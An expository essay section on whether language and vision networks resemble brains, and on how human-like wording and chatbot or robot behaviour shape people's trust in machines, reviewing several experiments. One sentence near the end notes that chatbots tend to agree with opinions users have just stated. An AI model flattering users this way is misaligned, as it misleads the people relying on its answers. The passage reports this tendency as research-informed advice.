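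Han and colleagues conclude that the organisation of language models mirrors that of the brain, but they used no brain recordings. They assigned tasks to brain networks using earlier research, and acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a scanner. Their social tasks concern emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms, and none measures trust. Even a distinct set of social neurons would correspond to only one of the four networks in Krueger and Meyer-Lindenberg's model of trust.

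### The microprocessor study

Disabling parts of a system can also mislead researchers about what those parts do. Jonas and Kording showed this by applying the methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled, one at a time, the transistors of a chip running video games. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need during the test. A scientist who did not know how the chip worked might instead announce the discovery of a "Donkey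 Kong transistor".

Recording activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they were not directly involved in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip looked rather like recordings from a brain. A more advanced analysis identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods came close to explaining how the chip runs a program, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data and could repeat any experiment perfectly.

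Someone who found units that a model needed to play the trust game, but not two other games, could make the same mistake, because the units might just handle the tripling of the money. Testing them on many tasks, as Han and colleagues did, makes this less likely. Jonas and Kording add that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the partner kept a promise.

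The study has limits as an argument about brains and networks. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, which has a very different design and may divide its functions more clearly among areas. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain.

### Good predictions from the wrong features

Networks trained to classify photographs predict brain responses to images better than other models do, so many researchers call them the best models of human vision. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) criticise the use of these predictions as evidence of a shared mechanism, arguing that a network can predict brain activity well while relying on features that people ignore.

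Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch revealed what kind of object was in the picture. A network trained on these photographs learned to classify them by the patches. They then used similarity analysis to compare the network with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. For some positions of the patches, the network matched the recordings about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

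The experimenters had arranged the patches to follow the distances between categories in the monkeys' brains, so the result shows that a false match is possible, not that it is common. But misleading features also occur naturally. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together. People shown a cat with the skin of an elephant call it a cat, while networks often classify it by its texture. A network could therefore use texture to predict a brain area that responds to shape. Similarly, it could use the pleasantness of stories about trust to predict a brain area that responds to trust.

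A network can also predict brain activity well for reasons that have little to do with how it works. Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Rankings vary between datasets too. In predicting activity in an early visual area, one network scored 0.783 on one dataset, which placed it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which placed it outside the top 110.

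Some researchers recommend controlled experiments that a model would probably fail if it were wrong. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one in which experimenters swapped the positions of an object's parts, so that what had been above was now below. People changed their classification, but the network did not. It had learned which parts were present but not how they were arranged, and ordinary test images had not revealed this.

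### Inferring mechanism from a match

Guest and Martin find that many claims about networks and brains rest on a logical error. If a network works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain recordings, but a network's activity could also correlate with them when it works differently. They give the example of a digital clock and a clockwork clock that show the same time. Someone who opened the digital clock would learn nothing about the gears of the clockwork one.

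They also accuse researchers of counting a network's successes as evidence of its likeness to humans while seldom counting its failures as evidence against that likeness. For example, changing a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice can make a network classify it as a gibbon. Researchers usually respond that the network needs different training or some adjustment.

A researcher can accept the logic and still treat a match as evidence, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often networks that work differently from the brain still match the recordings, and reverse inference from brain activity has a similar limit. The patches and the untrained networks suggest that such false matches may be common in many current comparisons.

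### Replies from defenders of network models

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues criticise networks without offering anything better. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that a model of vision has to work on any image, whereas the traditional approach of explaining one illusion or effect at a time covers almost none of the images people can see. They consider it reasonable to call the leading models the best available, though they do not think current networks are perfect.

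They also propose to settle the dispute by turning the findings that Bowers and colleagues cite into public tests. Their full reply, printed among the commentaries in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), reports early progress. On one test of how people perceive shape, some networks matched the human data as closely as the noise in those data allowed. Two of the other studies did not compare networks with people. Three more measured things such as reaction times, which networks do not yet have a standard way of predicting.

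Another reply in the same collection, by Tal Golan and colleagues, describes networks in its title as "not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses". Konrad Kording, of the microprocessor study, also co-wrote this reply. If networks are such a language, one network's failure to match people is evidence against that network, not against the whole approach.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to build networks that explain the results of psychological experiments, and DiCarlo and colleagues are adding such experiments to their tests. They still disagree about whether predicting brain activity across a wide range of images is good evidence in the meantime. The objection about shared mechanisms seems stronger, because a network can be the best available predictor without using the right features.

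The defence is also harder to apply to trust. Vision researchers have compared hundreds of networks on public collections of brain recordings, but no such collection exists for trust. In repeated trust games, a running average of how much each partner has repaid might predict much of the caudate activity without a language model.

### What a match would add

A match with the brain would add little support for the functional claim, which researchers can test directly by steering the network. It could give more support to the mechanistic claim if the match were specific to trust.

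To test whether a model's likeness to the brain is specific to trust, researchers could scan people while they play repeated trust games and give the model the same history of payments as text. A second set of games would have identical payments, but a random device would decide them instead of another player. If the model's activity predicted the difference in brain activity between the two sets better than the running average of payments and ratings of pleasantness did, the match would be hard to explain by payments or mood.

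The model would then have to pass tests based on other findings about people. In the experiment by King-Casas and colleagues, the trustee's caudate responded after the investor's decision in early rounds and before it in later ones. If a model playing the trustee worked similarly, the matching activity should appear after the text reporting the investor's decision in early rounds and before that text in later ones. Damage to the amygdala makes people more trusting, so weakening a state that tracks the threat of betrayal should lead a model to invest more without giving more in the dictator game.

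Passing all these tests would be good evidence that the model and the brain share some of the steps that lead to trust. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the human findings come from a few studies and may be wrong.

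## How human descriptions of machines affect people's trust

Calling a machine "trusting" or "trustworthy" could do harm even when researchers define the words carefully, because other people may then rely on it too much. Psychologists who study this have to separate the effect of how people describe a system (for example, by writing that it "knows" or "decides") from the effect of how the system behaves (for example, whether it is friendly or makes mistakes). Critics of human terms for machines mostly object to the descriptions, but there is much stronger evidence that behaviour affects trust.

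### Calibrated trust

High trust is harmful only if the machine can't do what people trust it to do. In an influential 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See described trust in a machine as calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* notes, in discussing self-driving cars, that too little trust can lead people to reject or underuse a system and too much can lead them to misuse it.

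In the made-up example below, a user follows a chatbot's advice whenever she expects it to be right more often than she would be alone.

| Task | Chatbot's accuracy | Accuracy she expects | Her own accuracy | Does she rely on it? | Accuracy she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a menu | 95% | 95% | 40% | Yes | 95% |
| Finding court cases | 60% | 90% | 80% | Yes | 60% |
| Adding up accounts | 98% | 70% | 85% | No | 85% |

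Her trust is calibrated for menus. She loses 20 percentage points on court cases because she trusts too much, and 13 points on accounts because she trusts too little.

A user with calibrated trust may rely on a system more or less often than it is right. If the user followed the menu translations only 95% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, her accuracy would fall to about 92%. Some mistaken expectations are also harmless. If she expected the chatbot to find the right court case 75% of the time, she would still be too optimistic, but she would do the work herself and lose nothing. A misleading description therefore does practical harm mainly when it changes whether someone relies on the system.

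### Changing only the words

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested product descriptions with 954 participants. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one using human terms such as "knows" or "chooses" and one avoiding them. Participants always saw one product of a pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms, and had to pick one.

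When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times and the one described in plain terms 2,441 times. The product described in human terms therefore received 51% of the choices, with a 95% interval of 49.6% to 52.4% if the choices are treated as independent. The split was almost the same, 2,529 to 2,439, when participants were asked which product would give its users better output.

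Two kinds of product were exceptions. In the pair of recommender systems, 70% of participants chose re-Commender when its pitch used human terms, and 58% chose it when its rival's pitch did. For an assistant called MonAI Maker, the figures were 66% and 55%. Both differences appeared in each of the study's two rounds, although Inie and colleagues used a different type of human wording in the second. For drones, participants preferred plain wording in the first round but not in the second. Preferences also varied with age, but this result was barely significant and was one of several comparisons between groups.

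A forced choice shows which product people trust more, but not whether they trust either one. Some participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils. The products were also fictional, so nobody had to rely on one.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the phrase "trustworthy AI", which Deroy had criticised on philosophical grounds. They had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", judge three scenarios about AI assistance in driving, and fill in a questionnaire. The label made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the AI (3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable", on a five-point scale), how accountable they held it, how confident they felt about using it, or their overall acceptance of the technology.

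Reading about "trustworthy AI" did make participants agree more that such systems care about our well-being, a judgement central to trust, with about 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher answer. They did not consider the systems more competent. They also expected the systems to be easier to learn to use, but that result would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the questionnaire's eight questions.

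This may be the confusion philosophers warn about, in which a word for reliability suggests goodwill, or participants may have been repeating the guidelines they had just read, which stated that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. Testing the effect of the label alone would require giving both groups the same guidelines and changing only the word.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a correlation between human-likeness and benevolence. In the experiment, 270 Reddit users saw an assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more versatile but had no other reliable main effect. After the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, participants who found the assistant more humanlike also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably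 as more able or honest. The researchers measured these judgements at the same time, so either could have influenced the other.

Longer texts might have a larger effect than a label or a short pitch. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants seven or eight pages of edited articles about language models or recommender systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about subjects such as responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of doctors and teachers. The researchers analysed 815 responses, including 97 from people who read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI instead.

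Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence for no effect. When they analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, which concerned whether AI will match human teachers.

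People who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, so the experiment could detect some changes of opinion. Hou and colleagues found that human wording made no difference to either opinion, and these are their most convincing null results. The warnings did not shift views on how responsible users and developers are for harm, so those questions may be hard to influence with any text.

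None of the questions measured trust directly. A single session also cannot measure how years of reading about machines that "think" have changed people's expectations, and participants in the plain condition had presumably already read many such descriptions. The three wording experiments are therefore evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a gradual one.

### Changing how a system behaves

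Earlier research found that giving a machine human features often increases trust. Adam Waytz and colleagues found this for a self-driving car, according to *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026). *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites a meta-analysis with a similar result for robots and other artificial agents. But there are many kinds of human features, and an average over them cannot show which ones affect trust.

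In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth, competence and empathy separately. Their 115 participants, mostly students, had more than 2,000 exchanges with the chatbot, which was based on Gemini 2.0, an older Google model. For 58 of the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the other 57, they set its cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the ratings rose from the minimal to the maximal setting.

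| What the researchers varied | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | +0.49 |

How human a chatbot seems is partly separate from how much people trust it. Competence raised trust by far the most but did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human, as did discussing relationships or lifestyle rather than biology or history, but neither increased trust.

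The size of the competence effect depends on how bad the worst chatbot was. Raising competence from minimal to medium added 1.97 points, while raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.34. A company that makes a reasonably good chatbot slightly better should expect a gain closer to 0.34 points.

The effect of cognitive empathy on trust may be an effect of competence. Setting cognitive empathy to maximal raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points, but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. A chatbot that identifies what a user wants to know gives a more useful answer, and participants may have trusted it for that reason.

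Warmth is a bigger problem for calibration. A friendlier tone does not make an answer about biology more accurate, but it raised trust by 0.60 points and perceived competence by 0.40 points. However, Kadambi and colleagues measured only what people reported. They did not test whether anyone followed bad advice because a chatbot was friendly, or whether participants could tell that the "competent" version was right more often.

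People do not always trust a robot more when it seems more human. In *Robot’s Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, a robot that spoke its "thoughts" aloud seemed animated and intelligent, but participants' trust rose just as much without the inner speech. This may be because the task involved no risk, so participants had little reason to ask whether they could depend on the robot.

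### When people know that ChatGPT decides

People may also change their behaviour just because they know a machine is making a decision, before they have seen anything it does. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played five games for money. In some cases, ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the resulting payment.

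In a version of the trust game in which players either trusted or did not, 74% trusted a human decision-maker and 62% trusted ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate was 56% when the other decision-maker was human and 49% when it was ChatGPT. When dividing money in the ultimatum game, participants offered 4.81 points if a person would respond and 4.53 if ChatGPT would.

A person received the money in both cases, so participants were not refusing to give money to a machine. But participants said they cared less about equality when the AI decided, so some of the 12-point drop in the trust game may reflect less generosity rather than less trust. Participants also rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 for the AI and 2.25 for people, on a scale from 0 to 4).

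The drop in trust disappeared when participants did not know who was deciding. They played much as they did with people, even though players in that condition had ChatGPT decide for them 41% of the time and participants expected others to use it. If participants had averaged their trust in the two kinds of decision-maker, trust would have been about 5 points lower than with a human. The method may partly explain the difference between conditions. Participants who knew who was deciding made one choice in case it was a person and another in case it was ChatGPT, and making both together may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

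Dvorak and colleagues also showed the decisions to 647 other people, who received a bonus for identifying those made by the AI. They had difficulty doing so unless they also saw written reasons. If ChatGPT's decisions were about as cooperative as people's, the lower trust was undertrust. The raters' difficulty makes this plausible but does not prove it, because a person looking at a few decisions could miss a difference in averages.

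### A robot that starts making mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tracked 50 men's trust in a robot as it went from reliable to unreliable. The men talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. Half met an expressive Pepper, which made eye contact, nodded and gestured. The others met a motionless version with the same script.

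In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three sessions with a robot called Pepper. In one task, he imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for a different one. In another, he ranked paintings and could revise his ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

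Self-reported trust fell sharply with both versions. A score for Pepper's influence on the men's decisions fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. These drops do not in themselves show miscalibration, since people should rely less on an adviser that stops making sense.

It is less clear whether the expressive robot lost more trust than it deserved. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. The researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), are more cautious in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*. They write that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. Reported trust predicted whether the men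 followed the robot's advice in the expressive version but not in the other. With only about 25 men in each group, though, this is weak evidence of a difference between the two robots.

The team recorded brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses a forehead sensor to track blood oxygen while people move and talk. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, one linked to noticing broken expectations and the other to working out what someone intends. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this pattern. The researchers suggest that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social violations and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

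That is a reverse inference, and other explanations are possible. An expressive partner who suddenly behaves strangely may be more surprising or harder to follow. The sensor measured only the front of the brain, so it could not show whether the amygdala or the insula responded as they might to a human betrayal.

Oxytocin in the men's saliva rose when the robot made errors. When the robot was expressive, men with higher levels trusted it less and took its advice less often. These results are surprising if one thinks of oxytocin as a bonding hormone, although the University of Zurich notes that its effect on trust between people has long been disputed. The researchers interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance.

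Stress could also explain the rise. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* cites several studies in which oxytocin increased with stress, and in its own experiment, levels fell after people interacted with a pleasant robot. Being interrupted by a robot that talks nonsense is probably stressful. In the main experiment, the errors always came at the end of a long session, so fatigue or boredom may also have contributed. Topoglu and colleagues describe additional analyses with a counterbalanced order as giving small support for the same pattern. The reported chain from brain activity to oxytocin to trust was exploratory, and nobody intervened on any of its steps.

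### When a human description misleads or helps

Describing a machine in human terms misleads people when it suggests an ability or motive the machine lacks. If a driver hears a car called "trustworthy" and concludes that it cares about him, he may expect it to warn him of dangers its designers never considered. He would then trust it too much in situations where nobody had tested it.

Human terms can also make people trust a system too little. In people, certain abilities usually go together, so someone who makes silly spelling mistakes may seem unlikely to be good at mathematics. A language model can have one such ability without the other. A user who thinks of the model as a person may therefore stop using it for tasks it does well after seeing one foolish answer. Similarly, if people do take an expressive robot's error as a sign of bad character, they may reject good advice they would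 have accepted from a plain machine.

Avoiding human terms does not guarantee that people will trust a machine the right amount. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes how a language model produces text, but may lead people to underestimate what it can do. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, knowing that ChatGPT was deciding made people less predictable in a game where both players gained by choosing the same option. When a human was deciding, 69% made the most common choice, compared with 60% when ChatGPT was. Participants who found the AI's decisions harder to predict also lost more. Thinking of ChatGPT as a person might have helped them coordinate, if it made the same choices as people.

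Everyday advice about chatbots is another likely case. A user told that a chatbot "wants to please you" can predict that it will tend to agree with an opinion they have just stated, and can avoid this by asking the question without giving an opinion. A user told only that the model predicts text would struggle to work this out. But the same phrase could also lead users to expect that the model will remember them or feel bad about a mistake, so its value depends on which predictions people draw from it.

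The wording experiments did not ask participants to predict what a system would do. To find out when human terms help, an experimenter could give people the same chatbot, described in either human or plain terms, and independently vary whether its tone is warm or neutral. Participants would earn money for correct answers and could pay a small fee to check any answer. The human description would be harmful if it led them to accept more wrong answers without checking. It would improve their calibration if it led them to check wrong answers more often and right ones less, even if their average level of trust stayed the same.
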